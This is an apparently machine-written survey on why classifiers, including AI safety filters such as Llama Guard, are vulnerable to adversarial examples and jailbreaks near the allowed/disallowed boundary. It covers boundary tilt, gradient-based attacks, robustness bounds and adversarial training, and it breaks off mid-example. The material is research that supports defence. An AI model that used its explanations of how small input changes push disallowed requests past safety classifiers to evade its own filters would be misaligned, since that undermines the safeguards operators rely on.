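# Adversarial vulnerability of AI classifiers near the boundary between allowed and disallowed behaviour

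## What an allowed set and a learned boundary are

A safety classifier is a program that sorts an AI system's inputs or outputs into allowed and disallowed. Companies that run language models commonly use one classifier to stop dangerous requests before they reach the model, and another to stop dangerous answers before they reach the user. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, name Meta's Llama Guard as a typical example. Developers collect examples, label each one as acceptable or not, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels, so nobody writes out the full sorting rule. The trained network can tell the two groups of examples apart. Some researchers suspect that this is weaker than having a description of either group, and that attackers can exploit the difference.

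### The rule and the classifier

The allowed set is everything the rule-maker intends to permit. For a chatbot, this is every request its operator wants answered. Everything else is the disallowed set. The true boundary separates the two sets and, as far as the rule-maker's intention is definite, exists before anyone trains a classifier. The learned boundary is where a trained classifier's decision changes between allowed and disallowed. Training items from the allowed set are allowed examples, and those from the disallowed set are disallowed examples. Learning theory calls them positive and negative examples.

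In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assume an oracle, a function that returns the true label of any input. In their experiments, a group of people serves as the oracle. The oracle may also return a "garbage class", for instance when the task is to read digits and the image shows no digit. A safety rule has no such class if the disallowed set is everything outside the allowed set. Every input then belongs to one of the two sets, even a string of random characters that the rule-maker never considered.

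Most classifiers compute a score, often an estimate of the probability that the input is allowed, and compare it with a threshold. Raising the threshold moves the learned boundary, so the classifier lets through fewer disallowed inputs but blocks more allowed ones.

An input's margin is its distance from the learned boundary under a chosen measure of distance. For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum n·x with a number b, the margin in ordinary straight-line distance is |n·x − b| when n has length one. For images, researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel or by the number of pixels that change. Text has no such ready measure, and Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, relied on experts to judge what counts as a small edit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that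 always puts inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

### Discriminative and generative models

A discriminative classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the input x. A generative model learns how the inputs themselves are distributed: p(x) for all inputs together, or p(x|y) for the inputs of one class. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, draw the line in the same place. A generative classifier gets from p(x|y) back to a label by Bayes' rule:

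p(allowed | x) = p(x | allowed) · p(allowed) / p(x)

Here p(allowed) is the share of allowed inputs among all inputs, and p(x) is the overall probability of meeting x in either class.

*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) notes that p(x|y) may contain a lot of structure that hardly affects the label, so modelling it seems an indirect way to classify inputs. A model of allowed chatbot requests, for example, has to capture their topics, length and spelling mistakes, most of which is useless for deciding whether a request is allowed. Yin models p(x|y) because it can help to detect off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, whichever side of the true boundary they are on.

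### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it even though its correct label has not changed. In an early demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of their range, in directions computed from the network under attack. The network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The definition requires the correct label to stay the same because, as Gluch and colleagues point out, an adversary with no limits could repaint a stop sign as a yield sign, and a classifier that then read "yield" would be correct.

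A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to do what its rules forbid. Gluch and colleagues list jailbreaks as the language-model counterpart of adversarial examples, but the parallel is loose because a jailbreak need not be a small edit of an existing input, and the failure may lie in the model's own training to refuse rather than in a separate classifier. Testing defences against either with a naive attacker makes them look better than they are. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, is a more demanding test.

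### Three places an input can lie

People say that classifiers are vulnerable "near the boundary" without saying which boundary they mean, and the phrase covers at least three different situations.

An input is borderline if it lies so close to the true boundary that a small change of content or intent changes its correct label. A request for help opening a locked car is fine if the car belongs to the person asking, but not if it belongs to a neighbour. Models can misclassify borderline inputs even without an attacker. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to test items from ten language datasets. The edits typically changed the right answer, and model performance fell by up to 25% in some cases. The experts worked without consulting any model, so they weren't looking for inputs that would fool one. Gaps in the data are part of the explanation. In one dataset about whether one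 sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does follow, so a model can score well by reacting to those words. Such a test can reveal a misplaced boundary, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove a boundary correct, because nobody can label every nearby input.

A large margin can cause errors near the true boundary. Tramèr and colleagues turned an image of a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and robust models still classified it as a 3. They then tested a defended classifier with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 of the pixel range could alter its correct answer. On images altered within that limit, the classifier's answers matched human labels 60% of the time when a program had made the changes, and 12% of the time, no better than chance, when people had made them by hand. The proof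 was valid, but the true boundary passed through the region it covered.

An input may also lie close to the learned boundary but far from the true one. Its correct label is clear, yet a small change to the input can change the classifier's decision. Ordinary adversarial examples are found in this region. Small changes suffice largely because an image has thousands of pixels and tiny changes to each can add up. Every classifier with a threshold has inputs next to its boundary, so being close to it is not in itself a sign of a fault. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why the learned boundary comes so close to inputs that any person would label without hesitation. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) placed inputs with 1,000 dimensions exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier.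 They found that the decision could flip even with no change to the input, because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. They then moved the inputs off the boundary in steps of a trillionth. After 2,400 steps, no ordering that they simulated could flip the decision, and in real repeated runs the flips ended after 700 steps.

Finally, an input may be far from all training data. It can then also be very far from the learned boundary and receive a confident score, so the resulting error does not occur near the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit classifier, which assigned a digit with more than 50% probability to 98.35% of them, at 92.8% average confidence. A radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored points, made no such errors.

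Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general version in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant within each. A straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the class scores change in proportion to the distance travelled, and in almost every direction the probability of some class tends to 1. Neither rescaling the final scores nor declining to answer when confidence is low fixes this, because the network's confidence is still high on these distant inputs.

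The theorem has limits that matter for safety classifiers. Hein and colleagues note that it applies only when inputs can grow without bound, which pixel values can't. Rashid and colleagues add that networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the internal signals, avoid the effect because their scores stay bounded. Many language models use such a step. But a bounded score can still be high, so the question for text has to be answered by measurement rather than by the theorem.

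### Two normal distributions

A small example puts numbers on most of this. Suppose that a single measurement x summarises each input. Allowed inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −2, disallowed ones a normal distribution with mean +2, both have variance 1, and the two classes are equally frequent. The log-odds of "allowed" are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

log [ p(x | allowed) / p(x | disallowed) ] = −(x + 2)²/2 + (x − 2)²/2 = −4x

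A discriminative classifier with enough data learns this line and admits every input with positive log-odds, which means every x below 0. It wrongly blocks 2.3% of allowed inputs and wrongly admits 2.3% of disallowed ones, and no rule based on x alone has a lower total error. An alternative rule ignores the disallowed class and admits only inputs within 2 standard deviations of the allowed mean, from −4 to 0.

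| x | Log-odds of "allowed" | Standard deviations from allowed mean | Discriminative classifier | Two-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 48 | 10 | admits | blocks |
| −2 | 8 | 0 | admits | admits |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | admits | admits |
| +2 | −8 | 4 | blocks | blocks |

At x = −12, the discriminative classifier gives log-odds of 48 that the input is allowed, or odds of about 7 × 10²⁰ to one. Yet the point lies 10 standard deviations from the allowed mean, where practically no allowed input ever falls. The odds are correct if the input came from one of the two distributions, because the disallowed mean is even farther away, at 14 standard deviations. But the classifier's output cannot show that the input probably came from neither.

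A generative classifier that knows both distributions perfectly gives the same answer, because Bayes' rule compares the two densities and their log ratio is again −4x. Both densities are tiny at −12, but dividing by p(x) cancels their overall scale. A generative model can offer protection there only by using p(x | allowed) by itself, as the two-deviation rule does.

On ordinary traffic, the two-deviation rule wrongly blocks 4.6% of allowed inputs, twice as many as before. It wrongly admits almost exactly as many disallowed inputs as before, since only about one in a billion of them falls below −4 by chance. The rule helps only if somebody deliberately sends inputs like −12 and those inputs really are disallowed, which can't be determined from the two distributions.

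Both rules admit a disallowed input at x = −0.1. This input is not unusual under a model of the allowed set, since roughly 6% of allowed inputs lie at least as far from their mean. Two inputs can share this value of x and have different correct labels, so no rule that uses only x can classify both correctly. A stricter threshold does help with this input. If the discriminative classifier admits only inputs with log-odds of at least 4, it blocks −0.1 and wrongly admits only 0.13% of disallowed inputs, but it also wrongly blocks 16% of allowed ones. It still admits the input at −12, whose log-odds exceed the threshold by 44.

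Showing a learned boundary that strays from the true one takes at least two dimensions. Suppose there is a second measurement, z, which is irrelevant to the rule and equals 0 in every training example. The classifier's log-odds become −4x + wz, and because z never varies, the training examples don't constrain the weight w. Suppose training leaves w at 40. A typical disallowed input at x = 2 has log-odds of −8, so raising z by a little over 0.2 gets it admitted, although its correct label hasn't changed. A model of the allowed set that had learned that z is always 0 would give the altered input a very low probability.

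### The claim in three parts

*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) briefly states the argument that connects these observations: discriminative classifiers model the boundaries between classes and are "consequently" more vulnerable to adversarial examples than generative ones. This inference relies on several unstated steps, each of which can fail independently.

1. Training a classifier to separate two classes leaves its learned boundary unconstrained away from the data.
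2. Attackers find the places where the learned boundary is wrong.
3. A model of the whole allowed set would flag the inputs that attackers find there.

The first statement holds by construction for the weight w. Whether it holds for a real network depends on what else shapes the boundary, such as the architecture and the choice of disallowed examples. One can test this by checking how classifiers behave on inputs unlike any they trained on.

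Even if the first claim is true, the second doesn't follow. A boundary may be badly wrong in regions that no usable input reaches, and the errors attackers exploit may lie among ordinary inputs, close to the true boundary. To find out for jailbreaks, researchers would need to measure where the successful ones lie.

The third statement has long been disputed. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) applied it by rejecting inputs with low likelihood under a generative model, and reported that this worked against many attacks of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tested a generative model that misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of their altered ones. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself, but left open that another form of generative training might help. The statement fails when an attack input is ordinary under the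 model, as −0.1 is. It also fails if the model gives high probability to inputs that resemble nothing in the allowed set. Hein and colleagues cited this defect in 2018 as their reason for not building a detector on a generative model.

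## How small input changes cross a learned boundary

In the example with two measurements, a small change turned a clear rejection into an admission because the weight on z was oversized. Goodfellow and colleagues showed by derivation that when an input has thousands of coordinates, small changes can have this effect without an oversized weight.

### The arithmetic of a linear score

Take a classifier that computes a score w·x and changes its decision at 0. An attacker may alter every coordinate of x by at most ε, so the altered input is x + η with each |ηᵢ| ≤ ε. Its score is

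w·(x + η) = w·x + Σ wᵢηᵢ

Each term of the sum is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore ε·Σ|wᵢ|, usually written ε‖w‖₁.

If a linear classifier has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, changing every input coordinate by ε = 0.05 in the direction given by the sign of its weight shifts the score by 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5. If each coordinate instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 0.05. An input with a score of 4 would need a random shift of 80 standard deviations to cross the boundary at zero, whereas someone who knows the signs of the weights can move it across deliberately. For n weights of equal size, the ratio between the two shifts is √n, so it grows with the number of input coordinates.

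Robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise added. The networks misread 86.2% of adversarial examples after training with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% without noise. In a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, an attack that moved each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

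The 10,000 weights form a vector of length 1, so the input with a score of 4 has a straight-line margin of 4. Its margin is only 4/‖w‖₁ = 0.04 when measured by the largest change to any one coordinate. The attack at ε = 0.05 changes each coordinate by only 0.05 but has a straight-line length of 5.

### Curved scores

A neural network's score f(x) is not linear, but over a short enough distance it is nearly so:

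f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·η

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a first-order estimate of the margin:

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

‖∇f(x)‖ is the gradient's ordinary length when the input change is measured by straight-line distance, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries when the change to each coordinate is limited. In both cases, an input with a very confident score can still lie next to the learned boundary if the score is steep there.

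The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on digits relies on this approximation. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. The same method with ε = 0.1 made a network misclassify 87.15% of images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

The estimate can be wrong where the score curves. For f(x) = x² − 1, the point x = 0.1 is 0.9 away from the nearest boundary, at x = 1, but the formula gives a margin of 0.99/0.2, or about 5. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. A defence that only flattens the score around the data can withstand the one-step attack without moving the boundary.

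### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers prefer nearly linear units because they are easy to train, but this linearity also lets small changes add up. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε step by step along one gradient direction, they found long unbroken stretches of error. This counts against an earlier explanation from Szegedy and colleagues, who had drawn attention to the problem shortly before. They suspected that networks were extremely non-linear, and that tiny pockets of error might be densely scattered through the input space. Linearity also helps to explain why an example made for one model often fools another. When a deep digit classifier and a simple linear one both misread an example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

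Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the scores of ordinary inputs also grow with the number of coordinates. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, more than 50 times as many, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the test digits took about the same average change per pixel, roughly 0.16. They also constructed two classes of images in which the left half is noise and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier separates these perfectly, and an attacker who follows its gradient to the boundary has to turn the right half grey, which makes the image ambiguous to a person too.

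The objection is sound, because the margin is the score divided by ‖w‖₁, which is the average contribution of each coordinate. In the earlier example, a score of 4 gives a margin of 0.04, less than the ε of 0.05. In the black-and-white images, the margin is 0.5. A linear classifier is fragile when it adds up many coordinates that each differ only slightly between the classes, and high dimension alone is not enough to make it fragile.

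*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located exactly where the linear pieces of a ReLU network meet. It found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and that the adversarial direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did. This rules out the strict version of the linear account, in which both inputs share one piece. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, in which the network is only approximately linear between them, since a function can have many slight kinks and keep roughly the same slope.

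If the looser version is right, networks are vulnerable because of the kind of function they compute, not because they are trained only on labels. A generative model built from the same nearly linear parts would have the same weakness.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial vulnerability to the angle of the learned boundary. Training and test images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. The boundary separates the classes inside that part but also extends beyond it, where the data do little to constrain its angle. If the boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to the data, every input is close to it.

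With a weight of 0 on the measurement z, the disallowed input at x = 2 has a straight-line margin of 2. With a weight of 40, the boundary tilts by 84 degrees and the margin shrinks to 8/√(4² + 40²), or about 0.2. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal this, because if z had a standard deviation of 0.01 in real traffic, the error rate would rise only from 2.28% to 2.33%.

Tanay and Griffin proved that the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples depends on the angle between its weights and the line joining the averages of the two classes. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary can make the examples arbitrarily strong without affecting performance. They then varied the regularisation, which penalises large weights. Under a heavy penalty, the boundary approached the one halfway between the class averages, and the classifier was hardest to fool. When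 the penalty was light, the boundary tilted to overfit the training data, and very small changes were enough to fool the classifier.

Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and the evidence for deep networks is indirect. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues compared two hypothetical sets of errors on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. One set, cut off along a direction of high variance, contained 1% of the digits, and its average distance from a digit was 6.59. The other, cut off along a direction of low variance, contained only 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance was 0.084. Errors can therefore lie very close to nearly every digit even when test digits almost never fall among them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that training on adversarial examples works by removing such tilt.

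Of the four accounts, tilting best supports the suspicion that learning only a boundary makes a classifier vulnerable. The labels don't determine the tilt, whereas a model of the inputs would flag the attacker's change, as in the example with z. But penalizing large weights also reduces the tilt, and doesn't require such a model.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because classifiers learn real patterns in images that mean nothing to people. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the label well even on new images, but a tiny change can reverse them. Training for accuracy alone favours any predictive pattern, whether or not a person could see it. The tilting explanation, by contrast, makes adversarial examples look like an accident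 of training.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a trained classifier assigned them to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" in the new training set while still looking like a dog. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), only non-robust features predict the labels in such a set. A new classifier trained on it nevertheless learned to classify ordinary, correctly labelled images. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the robust features, and a classifier trained normally on it had some resistance to attack.

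The experiments show that non-robust features exist and that attacks can exploit them, but not that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates out "adversarial bugs", which add or remove no feature of the data and exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that really useful features should also help a model learn good general-purpose representations of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a classifier can't discard them without also losing some of the detail that makes a dog recognisable.

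Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe a newer proposal that attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. A network may represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting the features overlap, and attacks may exploit this overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025) reported that training against attacks makes a network's internal signals easier to separate into distinct features, which fits the proposal. But researchers have no good way to measure the overlap in networks trained on real data.

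The features account gives a reason to doubt that modelling the allowed set will solve the problem. Non-robust features are part of the data distribution, so an accurate model of p(x|y) would include them too. Such a model might still assign low probability to an image that combines a dog's shape with a cat's fine texture, depending on how much the texture affected that probability relative to everything else in the picture.

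### Two concentric spheres

To avoid the complications of real images, Gilmer and colleagues used a synthetic task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Only a point's distance from the centre determines its class, and every direction is equally common.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The researchers then searched for errors along the surface of the spheres, so that every altered point stayed in its original class. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of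 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some.

The explanation is a theorem that holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A random point on a high-dimensional sphere has coordinates with a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so almost the whole sphere lies close to any equator one cares to draw. Errors keep the greatest average distance from other points when they all sit in one cap around a pole. Yet in 500 dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere reaches down to about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator, which is close to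 nearly every point. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million only raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances came close to the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues could see what had gone wrong by studying a simpler network, whose learned boundary is always an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies perfectly only if each of the 500 coefficients αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). The errors in the coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can choose a point along an axis whose coefficient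 is out of range. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from a perfect boundary and kept training it. After 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again, even though the average loss had kept falling, because the training objective rewards confidence on typical points and does nothing to prevent rare errors.

Suppose the inner sphere is the allowed set. All points on it are equally probable, including those the network gets wrong, so a filter that rejects improbable inputs would pass all the misclassified points to the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that there is no hope of finding a sign of tampering on this dataset. However, classifying points by whether they are at distance 1 from the centre produces no errors. A description of the allowed set therefore helps here only if it makes the decision itself, rather than screening inputs for a separate classifier.

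### A bound for smoothly generated data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a related limit for data that look more like photographs. They assume a smooth generative model, in which a function g turns a random vector z with d independent, normally distributed coordinates into an image g(z). Smoothness means that nearby vectors yield similar images. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

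Now take any classifier that puts no more than half of the data into any one class. In the space of z, a region that holds at least half of the probability comes within a distance of 2 of nearly all the rest, for much the same reason that a cap on a sphere does. Smoothness turns the short step in z into a small change of the image. The share of images for which a change of size η or less can alter the decision is therefore at least

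1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on d. If images are scaled to have the same typical length as z, about √d, then with L = 1 the change is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

The limit is loosest for two equally common classes and tightens as the number of equally common classes grows. Safety classifiers have two classes, but the disallowed one may be rare. If a classifier labels 1% of inputs as disallowed, the general form of the theorem implies that more than 99.9% of the disallowed inputs lie within 2L of an input it would allow. This holds only if a single smooth model generates all the inputs, which has not been tested for chatbot requests.

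Fawzi and colleagues also used the generative model g to modify any classifier, by replacing each input with the nearest image g can produce and classifying that image instead. An attacker who can make any change then needs at least half the distance required by an attacker who must stay within the data distribution. If the altered input lies at distance r from the original, the nearest producible image is at most r from the altered input, and so at most 2r from the original. The benefit could be large on CIFAR-10, where changes within the distribution had to be about 30 times as large as unrestricted ones to fool a standard network. The guarantee assumes that g describes the data exactly and that someone can find the nearest image.

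### How much is inevitable

Adversarial examples are avoidable on the spheres despite these theorems. A classifier that compares the distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every change shorter than 0.15. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues limits only classifiers that make some errors, and their ellipsoid network learned a perfect boundary when they trained it on 50 million fresh points instead of a million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a robust classifier for the spheres from the distances between data points, without building in the rule about radius. That classifier is guaranteed to resist only changes of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, or 0.0375 for radii of 1 and 1.3. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a general method for this conversion,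 but on the spheres the resulting classifier tolerates only smaller changes than the best possible classifier does.

For real images, the geometric limits on robustness are far above what classifiers achieve. An ordinary network on MNIST had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. A slightly larger hypothetical set of errors lay at a distance of 6.59, so the data leave room to increase the distance roughly fivefold at the same accuracy. The gap is wider in Fawzi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. Their theorem implies that for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length can alter any classifier's decision. A change of 0.02% was enough for a standard network, and 0.2% for one trained against attacks. These limits therefore explain little of the vulnerability that researchers measure.

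The smoothness assumption is open to challenge. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem would apply to human vision as well, so if people do withstand small changes, natural images can't come from a very high-dimensional smooth model. A model that uses a separate function for each class need not be smooth across classes, and if it isn't, the theorem's limit on robustness no longer applies. The theorem also counts every change of decision, including correct ones, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. In that case it means that most images are borderline, which is a property of the rule and the data rather than a flaw in what the classifier learned.

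### Adversarial training

The most effective defence on standard image benchmarks puts the attack into the training procedure. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to minimise its loss L on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each example:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ) ]

For a linear score, the inner maximum can be solved exactly. The worst alteration moves each example's score towards the boundary by ε‖w‖₁. With the earlier weights and ε = 0.05, the loss for a correctly classified example with a score of 8 is computed as if its score were 3. Training then favours weights that rely on a few strong signals over weights that add up many faint ones.

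Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss and pulls the result back inside the permitted range. Huang and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 within a range of 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10, where 255 is the full range of a pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early single-step version to reduce their digit network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

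Adversarial training still produces only a learned boundary, but it adds the assumption that each example's label also applies to nearby inputs. No person has checked those extra labels, and Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits that they can be wrong near the true boundary. Someone also has to decide in advance which changes don't affect the correct label, which is harder for text than for photographs.

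### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. The standard attack on images is AutoAttack. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it combines two versions of projected gradient descent with Fast Adaptive Boundary and Square Attack. Its settings are fixed and it checks its own convergence, so developers can't easily make a defence look stronger by running a weak attack. An adaptive attack might do better, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack is best treated as an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

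*Auto-ART* (2026) lists 43.21% accuracy for a baseline model from 2020 and 70.69% for a leading one from 2023 on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8/255 per pixel value. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% in 2026. In their results table, ℓ∞ means a limit on the change to each pixel value, and ℓ₂ means a limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
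|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 95.13% | 91.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 95.13% | 73.68% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 69.95% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 2.0 | 76.30% | 47.64% |

By these figures, a change of about 3% of the pixel range can still fool the CIFAR-10 model on nearly a quarter of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. These results may not be the best achieved. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a different, very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for adversarially robust models.

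Accuracy under attack falls as the allowed input change grows. For a smaller network with adversarial training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where guessing among ten classes would score 10%. Improving robustness under one measure of distance doesn't always improve it under another. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a redesigned version of the 2023 model gained 0.38 points under the ℓ∞ limit but lost 1.07 under the ℓ₂ limit.

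Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, known as clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 99.44% on CIFAR-10 for its conventionally trained reference model, about four points above the best robust model in its table. The gap remained substantial between models with the same architecture. A similar loss of accuracy in a safety classifier would mean more inputs wrongly blocked or admitted in ordinary use.

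Much of the recent improvement has come from generative models. The best recipes train the classifier on millions of artificial images from a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise from them. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a network trained without artificial images reached 55.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a similar network trained with 20 million of them reached 67.31%. They also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal signals, which raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09% in a setting with one million artificial images. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images, the figure fell to 62.62%. The gain from matching the signals is under one percentage point, but it seems to come from learning how images are distributed rather than from exposure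 to noise.

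## What allowed and disallowed examples can teach a learner

A network's learned boundary depends partly on the kind of function it computes and on how developers train it. The examples separately limit what it can learn, because two different allowed sets can both fit every example it has seen, and no choice of architecture can then settle which set is right. Learning theorists have studied since the 1960s which kinds of example remove this ambiguity, and they have found that allowed and disallowed examples help in very different ways.

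### Why allowed examples can't rule out a larger set

Suppose a learner knows that the allowed set is either all strings of letters or only those of even length, a pair that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) use as an illustration in *Language Generation in the Limit*. If the learner sees only allowed examples, and all of them have even length, both sets fit. An allowed string of odd length would rule out the smaller set, but no allowed example could rule out the larger set, because it contains every member of the smaller one. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes this obstacle as one-sidedness, meaning that the learner receives real information, but only from allowed examples.

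E. Mark Gold turned this problem into a game in 1967. The game uses a list, possibly infinite, of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The learner knows the list and can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and shows its members one at a time. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat strings, but must eventually show every member of K. After each example the learner guesses which candidate is K, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some step on, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that step.

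With only two candidates, the learner wins by guessing "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switching to the other candidate. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that no fixed number of examples is enough, since the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one.

If the list of candidates is infinite, the learner may never identify the right one. This example simplifies one from Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Let Aₙ be the set of all whole numbers from −n upwards, so that A₀ is {0, 1, 2, …} and A₁ is {−1, 0, 1, …}. The candidates are A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and the set Z of all whole numbers, positive and negative.

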